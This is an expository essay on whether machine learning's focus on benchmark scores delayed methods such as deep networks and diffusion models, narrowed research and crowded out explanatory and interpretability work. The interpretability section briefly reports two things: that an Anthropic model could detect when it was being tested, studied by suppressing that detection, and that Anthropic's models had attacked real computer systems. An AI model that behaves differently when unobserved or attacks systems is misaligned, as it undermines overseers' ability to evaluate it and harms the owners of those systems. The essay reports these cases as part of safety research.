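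The earlier groups knew that bigger networks would help. *Size matters*, by Ellis and Morgan, measured how the error rate depended on the size of the network and the amount of training data. Robinson and colleagues report a test of four sizes with four amounts of data, in which errors kept falling as long as the network and the data grew together. But their largest network, with about 2.5 million adjustable parameters, took 21 days to train on 142 hours of speech, on purpose-built hardware.

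The 2012 network had roughly 45 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, and learned from 309 hours. If training time grows in proportion to both, the 1998 machine would have needed

21 days × (45/2.5) × (309/142) ≈ 820 days

or more than two years for a single attempt. Researchers usually need many attempts to find out what works, so no change in reviewers' attitudes could have produced this result in 1998.

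Slow computers also misled people about which design was best. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, give three reasons for the revival. The networks were deeper, they could be trained because of sensible starting values and much faster hardware, and they had far more outputs. The 2012 network distinguished 9,304 variants of speech sounds, defined by the sounds before and after them. Robinson and colleagues had experimented with the number of outputs and concluded that networks worked best with few, which was probably true of small networks.

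A demand for winning scores could have done more damage in the years just before the breakthrough. Deng and colleagues recall that the first deep network for speech, presented at a workshop in 2009, was only slightly better than the best rival on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. Researchers at Microsoft looked at the two systems' mistakes as well as their scores, and the mistakes were so different that the researchers thought the network was worth pursuing. The same analysis would have justified that decision if the network had scored slightly lower, but fewer people might have bothered to examine its mistakes.

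### Computer vision

Yann LeCun's neural networks were among the best methods for reading the handwritten digits of MNIST in the 1990s, and banks used them to read a substantial share of American cheques. They did worse on photographs of everyday objects. In *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009), Kevin Jarrett, LeCun and two colleagues reported about 65 per cent accuracy on Caltech-101, a popular collection with 101 kinds of object, when they trained on 30 pictures of each. The best combinations of hand-designed features got more than 75 per cent. A leading vision conference accepted the paper, which also reported record results on digits and on photographs of toys.

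Other work met resistance. According to the participants, the organisers of NeurIPS rejected a proposed workshop on deep learning in 2007. Hinton, LeCun and others held an unofficial one nearby with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The institute's small programme supported much of the research on deep learning while it was unpopular.

The best-documented complaint dates from early 2012, when LeCun withdrew a paper from the vision conference CVPR after very poor reviews. The paper described a network that labelled each part of a scene as road, sky, building and so on. In a letter to one of the organisers, which soon circulated widely, LeCun said the network beat all published results on three standard datasets and was ten times faster than its competitors. He added that papers on learned features had always struggled at vision conferences. ICML accepted the paper a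 few months later.

LeCun was not a neutral judge of his own reviews. But if he described the results correctly, the episode counts against the claim that rewarding better scores delays better methods, because reviewers who cared only about scores would have accepted the paper. Instead, they marked down a method that already scored better than the alternatives, apparently because they distrusted a system that learned its own features when experts had spent years designing them.

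The ImageNet competition ended the argument later that year. Entrants' programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as correct if the true class was among the program's five best guesses. The best error rate in the competition's first two years was 25.8 per cent, and nobody had entered a deep network. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, or 15.3 per cent with extra training pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

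### Machine translation

In the early 2010s the best translation programs were *phrase-based*. They cut a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations in huge tables and reordered the results. In 2013 Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom proposed having a neural network read the whole sentence and then write the translation one word at a time. Two Spanish groups had tried something similar in 1997, but their networks and vocabularies were far too small to compete.

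Researchers score translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human's. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published the results below, for translation from English into French, in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (ICLR 2015).

| System | All test sentences | Sentences with no unknown words |
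|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 33.30 | 35.63 |
| Best new network | 28.45 | 36.15 |

On the full test the network lost by nearly five points, a large margin. Its vocabulary contained only 30,000 words in each language, so it failed on rarer words. By splitting the results, Bahdanau and his colleagues showed that the deficit came from a specific fault that might be fixable. ICLR accepted the paper for one of its few talks. The network's method of *attention*, which lets it draw on the relevant words of the original sentence, later became the basis of modern language models.

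*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google, averaged five networks and scored 34.81 on the full translation test. That beat the standard phrase-based system but not the record of 37.0. NeurIPS still accepted the paper.

Other researchers fixed the problem with rare words within months, and in 2016 the University of Edinburgh's neural systems were best or joint best in seven of the eight language pairs they entered at the main annual translation contest. Google began moving its public service to neural translation the same year. The method had taken about three years to get this far, with companies and universities competing to improve it. By then nearly everyone in the field had seen what neural networks had done for speech and images, so researchers were much more receptive to a promising method that still scored below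 its rivals than they would have been in 2005.

### Diffusion models

A *diffusion model* makes pictures by removing noise. To train one, researchers take a real image and mix in random noise:

noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

They lower *a* from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over many steps, until only static is left. The network learns to reverse this process, so it can turn fresh static into a new picture step by step.

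Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues introduced the idea at ICML in 2015, in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. On handwritten digits, their model scored slightly below a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. They claimed the best result on artificial pictures of overlapping discs, a test that few people used. The model's pictures of real objects were blurry, and for the next four years most researchers working on image generation used adversarial networks.

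In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, at Stanford, got good results from a closely related method. A year later Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* at NeurIPS. They used a better network and a simpler training goal, predicting the noise added to a picture. The standard measure of quality, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better. Their model scored 3.17 on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, level with the best adversarial networks. In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Their model scored 4.59 on larger ImageNet pictures, where the leading adversarial network scored 6.95.

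The models were still much slower than adversarial networks. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, by Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Ermon, reported that making 50,000 small pictures took about 20 hours with Ho's method and less than a minute with an adversarial network. ICLR published that paper in 2021 because it reduced the gap, so in this case researchers could publish by working on a known weakness.

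A lack of hardware doesn't explain this delay well. Ho and his colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model in under eleven hours on one of Google's machines for neural networks. Going by the chips' advertised speeds, four of the best graphics cards of 2016 could have done the same in about five days. The CIFAR-10 dataset dated from 2009, and the main parts of the network were available by 2016 or soon after. Someone still had to think of combining them in the right way, and the method may have come late simply because nobody had done so.

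Diffusion models might have improved sooner if more researchers had worked on them. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Andrew Gordon Wilson complains of "too much of a herd mentality in research" and gives adversarial networks as his example. He thinks people follow popular topics because doing so brings quick attention. In 2017, a modest improvement to an adversarial network was more likely to be published than a diffusion model that produced blurry pictures, which is the incentive the critics describe. But adversarial networks also attracted people because their pictures looked better.

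### Capsule networks

An ordinary vision network can recognise an eye, a nose and a mouth without keeping track of exactly how they fit together. Hinton thought this was a serious mistake. In a *capsule network*, small groups of artificial neurons, called capsules, represent whether a part is present and its position, size and angle. Each capsule predicts where the whole object should be, and the network recognises a face when the predictions from the eyes, nose and mouth agree.

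Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton presented a working capsule network at NeurIPS in 2017, in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. On MNIST it got 0.25 per cent of digits wrong, compared with 0.39 per cent for an ordinary network they built as a baseline. It also did better on pairs of overlapping digits. But on CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks combined got 10.6 per cent of images wrong, while the best ordinary networks got about 3 per cent wrong. The researchers said ordinary networks had done about as badly when people first tried them on that dataset.

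Capsule networks were about as favorable a case as the argument for patience could have had. A major conference published the method, its best-known inventor was famous for having been right about an unpopular idea, and hundreds of papers followed. Even so, capsule networks have never become competitive on large collections of photographs. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Matthias Mitterreiter and his colleagues found that the networks did not learn the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was supposed to be their advantage, and that many capsules went unused as the networks grew deeper.

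Capsules may have failed partly because of the software available. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), the Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard complained that capsules ran very inefficiently because programmers had optimised that software for the operations that ordinary networks use. Nobody knows how well capsules would have done with equally good software. Still, they were not held back by difficulty getting published, and so far they look like one of the many methods that start out worse than existing ones and don't catch up.

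| Method | How it compared at first | Who kept it going | What made it win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks for speech | About half as many errors again in 1998 | A few laboratories, with European and other public money | Faster computers, more layers and more outputs |
| Neural networks for vision | Good on digits, behind on photographs | A few professors and a small Canadian programme | Graphics cards and a much larger dataset |
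| Neural translation | Nearly 5 BLEU points behind in 2014 | Universities and Google | Attention, and a fix for rare words |
| Diffusion models | Slightly behind on digits, blurry on photographs | A handful of researchers until 2019 | A better network and a simpler training goal |
| Capsule networks | Ahead on digits, three times the errors on CIFAR-10 | Hinton's group and many followers | Has not won |

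### Hardware, data and unsolved training problems

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave the best-known alternative explanation in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says that an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had worked out the main ingredients of deep vision networks by 1989. But processors then carried out instructions largely one at a time, while a neural network needs a huge number of multiplications that can run in parallel. Companies eventually made cheap chips that could do this for video games, and in 2007 Nvidia made them much easier to program for other purposes.

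Hooker's account fits the order in which the five methods succeeded. Neural networks for speech and vision succeeded within about five years of 2007. Translation and diffusion networks could use the same chips and existing software, and they advanced faster once people took them up. Capsule networks were poorly suited to the chips and stalled. But with only five cases, this is not very strong evidence, and Hooker's account can't explain why diffusion models didn't succeed until 2020.

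The influence of hardware and software tools also overlaps with the publishing incentive. If companies and programmers build tools for whichever method is winning, each new record makes it harder for the next rival to compete. Hooker worries about this because chips have become more specialised since 2012. A method that needs different hardware must now beat one that has had billions of dollars' worth of engineering, and its inventors will find it harder to publish a fair comparison.

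Shortage of data mattered more in vision than in speech. Before ImageNet, the main object-recognition contest was PASCAL VOC, which in 2010 had 19,737 pictures in 20 classes. ImageNet had about 1.46 million in 1,000 classes that year. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that neural networks typically need large datasets to do well, while other methods can often do better on small ones. The old benchmarks therefore unintentionally favoured the old methods. When Jia Deng and colleagues published the ImageNet collection in 2009, some people asked why anyone would want thousands of kinds of object when programs could not yet recognise one properly.

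Unsolved training problems are the hardest of these explanations to separate from the incentive. In the 1990s nobody could reliably train a network with many layers, because the signal that tells each layer how to change tended to fade as it passed back through the network. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues got round this by *pre-training* the layers one at a time on unlabelled data, and many people credited the revival to that discovery. But researchers later learned that pre-training was unnecessary when they had plenty of labelled data. According to Deng and colleagues, pre-training in that case mainly gave the starting weights roughly the right size, which simpler methods could also do.

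So part of what had blocked deep networks was a fairly simple mistake in setting them up. A larger community might have found it years earlier, and the community was small partly because neural networks did not produce winning papers. But the mistake is much easier to find when an experiment takes a day than when it takes three weeks. Hinton and colleagues say that both the hardware and the learning algorithms were inadequate in the 1990s. They had personal reasons to blame hostile reviewers, so this account is somewhat more credible because it blames technology instead.

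### Who gained when the field changed

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Honglin Bao, Beichen Lu and Kai Li followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, using their papers at those two conferences until 2022. For each author and year, a language model compared the titles and abstracts of the new papers with those of the author's earlier ones. This gave a persistence score from 0, for completely different work, to 100. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year.

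They then compared each author's more persistent years with the same author's less persistent ones, controlling for the number and standing of co-authors. After 2013, a ten-point increase in persistence was associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentiles lower, but about 0.28 more papers a year. The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and grew to about 2.8 percentiles by 2022. Authors who had been prolific and those in large or long-standing teams changed direction least.

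These figures fit the critics' argument in one important way, because people who stayed with familiar work published more papers even as the rest of the field paid less attention to that work. Anyone whose job depended on the number of papers had a reason not to move to something new, although moving would probably have brought more citations. But the causation could also run the other way, since an author who publishes six papers in a year is unlikely to start something new in each one.

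The loss of citations is less certain than the gain in papers. When the researchers matched 926 pairs of persistent and less persistent authors with similar records before 2013, the persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one percentile lower, a difference that chance could easily have produced. In the main analysis, topic popularity explained about a fifth of the citation penalty. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

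The study also begins too late to settle whether the conferences delayed deep learning. Everyone in it had published at one of them by 2012, so it leaves out researchers whose every submission had been rejected. It mostly covers a period when the conferences had begun to favour deep learning, and the topics at ICML and NeurIPS were moving steadily closer to those at ICLR, deep learning's own conference. These two conferences adapted within a few years once deep learning was outperforming other methods.

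### How a test score changed people's minds

Supporters of neural networks had argued for them since the 1980s without persuading most computer vision researchers. Experts had judged the networks slowly and on many grounds, and this kept them out of favour until a single test score, in the 2012 ImageNet competition, brought them back. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later wrote that the mainstream vision and machine learning communities had largely abandoned them until that competition. By 2014, according to Dotan and Milli, nearly all the competition's entries were deep networks.

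At the workshop where the organisers announced the 2012 ImageNet results, people argued about whether success at sorting pictures would carry over to finding objects in a scene. The doubters named an older test of this that they respected, PASCAL. In *Rich Feature Hierarchies for Accurate Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (2014), Ross Girshick and three colleagues at Berkeley trained a network on ImageNet, adjusted it for PASCAL and improved on the best previous score there by more than 30 per cent.

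Dotan and Milli are more sceptical about what the scores proved. They note that deep networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had won four vision competitions in the sixteen months before ImageNet, with far less effect. A win therefore persuades people only if they already think the contest matters. Dotan and Milli argue that the 2012 result also changed what people counted as progress, because from then on they judged methods mainly where data and computing power were plentiful, the conditions that suit deep networks best. Someone with little data, or who cared about the cost of electricity, might have ranked the methods differently.

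This is a fair objection to calling deep networks better in every way, but a weaker one to the claim that the test corrected a mistake. Most sceptics in 2011 expected networks to do badly, and the result was a surprise. They had not predicted that networks would win with a million pictures and objected only to using that many. The four earlier wins also suggest that the field had paid too little attention to scores, at least when they came from unfashionable methods.

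### How much delay is left to explain?

Counting only the years after a method became practical limits how much delay can be attributed to the incentive. Cheap programmable graphics chips arrived in 2007. Deep networks had their first good result in speech in 2009 and were broadly accepted by 2012, and researchers spent much of the time between making them work with large vocabularies. In vision, AlexNet won the ImageNet contest only two years after the first contest supplied enough pictures. Publication incentives can therefore directly account for perhaps two or three years of delay in each field. Neural translation had almost no delay left to explain. Diffusion models had about four years, from 2016 to 2020, though some of that was probably the ordinary time it takes to have a good idea.

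These figures are upper limits for the years they cover, but they leave out slower effects. If work on neural networks had been easier to publish in the 1990s, more people would have studied them, and somebody might have solved the training problems sooner or built suitable chips before the games industry did. Nobody knows how much time this would have saved. It may not have been much, since the hybrids for speech had money, special hardware and places to publish for a decade and still did not catch up.

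Most of the leading figures who kept these methods going were professors with permanent posts or researchers at large companies, so they could get through a few years of poor results, which most doctoral students could not. Like the famous cases from the physical sciences, these five histories leave out any method whose inventor gave up after it lost to the baseline, and the incentive may do most of its damage to such methods.

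## Has the incentive narrowed research and crowded out explanation?

Since 2013 machine learning researchers have concentrated on neural networks, and in many subfields they have tested them on fewer and fewer datasets. The reward for better scores probably contributed. But neural networks also kept outperforming other methods, and the companies that came to pay for much of the research had their own reasons to build bigger ones. Papers that explain something without improving a score can still win the field's top prizes. Conference reviewers now have less influence over the field's direction because leading laboratories leave much of their work unpublished.

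### Methods that stopped growing

Koch and Peterson estimated how much the 90,000 papers they studied dealt with each family of methods between 1993 and 2018. Before 2013 no family dominated for long. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose workings a person can follow, were popular until the early 1990s. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, then became fashionable because they predicted well and had mathematical guarantees. In the 2000s researchers turned to Bayesian models that grow more complex as needed to fit the data. These families were fairly similar in accuracy, so researchers could choose between them for other reasons.

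In 2013 work on neural networks rose sharply, while work on the other families of methods stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson write that the other families "effectively faded away", by which they mean that those families' share of a fast-growing field fell. As many people may have been working on them as before. The shift seems to have come from newcomers choosing neural networks, not from anyone driving the older methods out.

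Koch and Peterson also noticed that tables of final accuracy have largely replaced *learning curves*, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. A method that does better than its rivals with 1,000 examples but slightly worse with 60,000 would look interesting on a learning curve, but the table shows only the second result.

They go further and say that nobody made a major innovation in neural network design between 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer used in today's language models, and 2021. Andrej Karpathy, a founder of OpenAI, went back to LeCun's 1989 network in 2022 and found it "remarkably familiar, except it is smaller". But the claim that there was no major innovation is too strong for the whole field. Diffusion models, which overtook adversarial networks in those years, used familiar network parts but trained them to do something quite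 different. The label "neural network" is so broad that researchers who work only on neural networks can still disagree widely.

### Datasets and topics

Bernard Koch and three other colleagues looked at datasets in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). They used records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the data they used, and measured how unequally researchers in each specialism spread their attention from 2015 to 2020. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For n datasets, where xᵢ is the number of papers that use dataset i,

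G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) / (n² × average of x)

If 100 papers use four datasets equally, G is 0. If they split 70, 20, 5 and 5, the differences add up to 210 and G is 210/(16 × 25), or about 0.53.

Koch and his colleagues found that dataset use became more concentrated over the period in most specialisms. Researchers often used datasets built for other tasks, even when their own specialism was producing new ones. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Language processing was a partial exception, since its researchers made and used more datasets of their own.

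Shared benchmarks require some concentration on the same datasets, but that concentration gives a few institutions a great deal of influence over which problems count. It also makes the field depend more on whether those datasets happen to suit the best methods.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied topics instead. They sorted AI preprints, papers that authors post online before or without peer review, into topics by the words they contain, then calculated how diverse the collection was. A standard measure of this kind gives each topic a share p of the papers and each pair of topics a distance d, and adds up

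pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

over all the pairs. If half the papers are about recognising photographs and half about recognising video, and the distance between the two is 0.2, the diversity is 0.05. If the second half are about logical proof, at a distance of 0.9, it is 0.225. A field can therefore add many topics without becoming much more diverse, if the new ones resemble the old.

Klinger and colleagues concluded that diversity had stagnated in recent years, a milder finding than Koch and Peterson's "monoculture". The two studies measure different things, and researchers who all use neural networks can still apply them to a wide range of subjects. Both studies' data end before language models began to dominate the field in late 2022, so the results probably understate how much attention one kind of model gets today.

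### The bitter lesson

Koch and Peterson blame the narrowing partly on the publishing standard. If a paper matters only when it reports a record, the safest way to build a career is to make small changes to the current top-scoring model, which since 2013 has nearly always been a neural network.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, offered an explanation more flattering to researchers in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those designed around human strategy, statistical speech recognisers beat those based on phonetics, and neural networks beat hand-designed features in vision. If Sutton is right, researchers left the other approaches because those approaches were worse, and a field that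 kept them all going for the sake of variety would waste much of its effort.

But Sutton's history also supports the critics of score-chasing. He says that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but later stops helping and can even get in the way. Researchers who judged each paper by its immediate gain would have kept choosing the approach that eventually lost. The lesson favours methods that improve with more computing, including those that still score lower. It doesn't imply that today's networks will remain the best approach. In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that language models, which learn by imitating human text, were the right path to intelligence.

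The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that even the winning vision networks contained human knowledge, because their designers had built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat if it moves to another part of the picture. Still, few people would now deny that scale matters enormously. Language models had improved so much by September 2026 that Terence Tao and other leading mathematicians accepted that the models could solve major open problems.

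Small tables of data, such as hospital records with a row for each patient, provide some evidence about which explanation is better. Léo Grinsztajn and two colleagues showed in 2022 that combinations of decision trees still predicted better than neural networks on typical tables with around 10,000 rows. Koch and Peterson point out that millions of people use such older tools every day. If researchers had simply followed what works, more of them might have kept working on trees. The evidence is weak, though, because a mature tool may need less research and NeurIPS did publish the comparison.

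The two explanations can also both be true. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and continuing work on an alternative. Those who work on the alternative get only a small part of the benefit if it is needed later, so nearly everyone sensibly works on the dominant technology, and society ends up with too few alternatives. They also quote the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who said that backpropagation, the procedure for training neural networks, was for decades "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything". Tenenbaum hoped his own approach might also succeed eventually, but thought it could take another twenty years.

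### What the companies wanted

Bigger networks need more computers and more data, and companies had both. Google set up its Brain laboratory in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013. Koch and Peterson estimate that the American government spent just over 6 billion dollars on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least 20 billion. Kenneth Church, who had praised the government's speech tests and later ran a laboratory at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters".

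Companies had good reasons to prefer scale regardless of any incentive to publish. A senior Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson anonymously that adding data and computing guarantees improvement, while intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. François Chollet, who created the popular neural network software library Keras, said the field had been in diminishing returns "for years" and would eventually have to explore new directions. Companies have since spent far more, and the models have kept improving quickly.

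Klinger and colleagues compared AI research at companies and universities, which helps separate the effect of money from that of publishing. They found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and was more influential. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, the social effects of AI and uses such as health care.

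Academic research is less narrow than company research, even though academics depend on publications for their jobs at least as much as company researchers do. This suggests that money did more than the publishing standard to narrow research. However, academics may have more varied topics only because they can't afford the largest experiments. The two groups also submit papers to the same conferences and use the same benchmarks, many of which come from companies, so a company's choice of problem can become the publishing standard for everyone else.

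### Alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NeurIPS for a paper they had published there ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi complained that machine learning had become alchemy. He said he missed the "rigor police" he remembered from the 2007 conference, who would ask hard questions about any method its inventors couldn't justify.

Rahimi accepted that machine learning worked when he compared it to alchemy. Alchemists had made real advances in metals, glass and dyes, but they also believed in cures that harmed people. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for health care or elections. He described people whose training runs failed after a trivial change in the software, and who had no way of working out why. His favourite example was *batch normalisation*, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's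 layers. It was popular because it made training faster. The usual explanation was that it kept the distribution of those numbers stable, but he knew of no evidence for that. He wanted researchers to do more simple experiments and prove more simple theorems.

In a Facebook reply the same week, LeCun called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Understanding is good, he wrote, but inventing methods is also a goal, and inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He called Rahimi's attitude dangerous, because the same preference for methods with good theory had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite evidence that they worked.

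LeCun was right about the order of events, but his examples don't show that explanatory work will get done without support. Sadi Carnot published the first great work on thermodynamics in 1824, more than a century after the first practical steam engines. It contained no better engine, and hardly anybody read it for ten years. Carnot was an army engineer on half pay and didn't need the work to succeed, but a doctoral student with an equally good explanation might need theirs to.

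Koch and Peterson say that leading figures in machine learning now widely accept the sceptics' criticism. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer, ended a 2020 paper on improved versions of it by attributing their success to "divine benevolence".

### Explanations that won prizes

Conferences did publish answers to questions like Rahimi's. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and three colleagues at MIT tested the usual explanation, that batch normalisation works by keeping distributions stable. They added random noise after each rescaling step, which made the distributions less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. The network still trained about as well as one with normal batch normalisation. They concluded that stability wasn't the reason the technique works, and argued that it instead makes the error change more smoothly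 as the network learns. NeurIPS accepted the paper within a year of Rahimi's speech, although it didn't improve any test scores.

An earlier paper had even more influence. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio, Moritz Hardt, Recht and Oriol Vinyals asked why large networks work on new images at all. A common answer was that something limits the patterns a network can fit, so it has to learn real regularities. They tested this by replacing the labels of the CIFAR-10 pictures with random ones, so that there was no real relationship between pictures and labels to learn.

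| Labels | Deliberate limits on the network | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 100% | 89% |
| True | No | 100% | 86% |
| Random | No | 100% | 10% |

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reported that a network trained on randomly labelled images memorised the labels perfectly, then did no better than chance on new images. The same network could also have memorised the real labels, so a limited capacity to memorise cannot explain why it does well on new images after training on real ones. Removing the standard techniques for discouraging memorisation made little difference to that performance. The paper won a best paper award at ICLR in 2017. Other researchers later found that very large networks often predict better than medium-sized ones, which classical statistics had not led them to expect.

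These cases show that machine learning conferences don't publish only winning methods. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary explanatory paper's chances, because prizes go to exceptional work. Unlike many explanatory papers, the prize-winner also had a startling number that even a hurried reviewer could understand.

### Looking inside networks

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained network works. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI compared this work to early biology under the microscope. They found, for example, that part of a vision network recognised cars by combining detectors for windows at the top with detectors for wheels at the bottom. They thought interpretability should be a natural science, in which researchers make claims about what is inside a network and others try to refute them, rather than a field judged mainly by an agreed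 score.

They published in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had helped found for clear explanations with interactive diagrams. The journal stopped taking papers in 2021, partly because its volunteer editors were exhausted. By then Olah had helped start the AI company Anthropic, whose interpretability team publishes mostly on its own website. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), for example, published a short report there, in *Circuits Updates*, on a better tool for reading which concepts a model is using. Results of this kind rarely become conference papers. The team asks readers to treat such reports like preliminary findings that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

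Publishing outside the conferences does not mean the conferences refused the work. Researchers with secure jobs at a company can choose a format that suits them, and ICLR has accepted interpretability papers without improved scores. One, by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023, worked out how a tiny network had learned to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 113. The network had turned the numbers into waves and was using a formula from school trigonometry:

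cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the network then computed waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which all peak together only when c is the right answer. A one-line program does this sum better, so the explanation was the paper's whole contribution. Journals publish such work too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from many companies and universities, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

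Larger networks proved much harder. Many of their artificial neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-describe the first one's activity as a mixture of simpler features. In early 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in a blog post that these features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple linear classifier trained on the same activity. This comparison with a standard baseline helped change the direction of the research. Later that year Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress on them.

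Nanda, who leads the team, gave an example in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers had found that one of the company's models could often detect when it was being tested. They could suppress the internal activity linked to this detection and check whether the model behaved worse when it no longer detected a test. They didn't need a complete explanation of the network to do this.

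Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explained that the team had mainly tried to fully understand how networks work, but was now putting more effort into research likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the need for safety research had become urgent. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who only read a model's output can miss what it is doing. The team had also been asked to investigate why Anthropic's models had attacked real computer systems. It will still do some basic research on how models think.

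Both teams work for companies that need to control the models they sell, and neither changed direction to please conference reviewers. Even so, they now judge explanations by their usefulness on measurable tasks, which is close to the standard that Olah and his colleagues had wanted to avoid. A test may have saved them years of work on a poor tool, but it could also lead them to give up too early.

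Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons in early vision networks looked confusing mainly because of ordinary design faults. Later designers fixed those faults for other reasons, and he reports that at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of an improved network are easy to interpret. If he is right, the field gave up too early on studying networks directly and spent years building tools to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis, and his company would benefit if it were true.

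### Work that never reaches a reviewer

Google published the Transformer at NeurIPS in 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI won a best paper award there for GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but it took more than a year to publish the methods in a journal, according to *Scientific American*. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven, told the magazine that commercial interest often keeps such work private.

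Outside evaluators run into the same secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up.

The publishing standard therefore influences the most advanced research less than it did in 2017. A company can keep working on a method that performs worse than its rivals for as long as its managers are willing to pay, without having to persuade a reviewer. But outsiders often can't check the company's successful results, and they don't learn which methods failed, so two laboratories may waste months on the same failed method without knowing it. The thousands of people who still submit to conferences, many of them students, work under the old incentives and with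 less information about what the best systems do.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do part of this research, and they are better at the parts that have a score. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

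Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. They are improving at tasks that need judgement too. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of models a year earlier were clearly below it.

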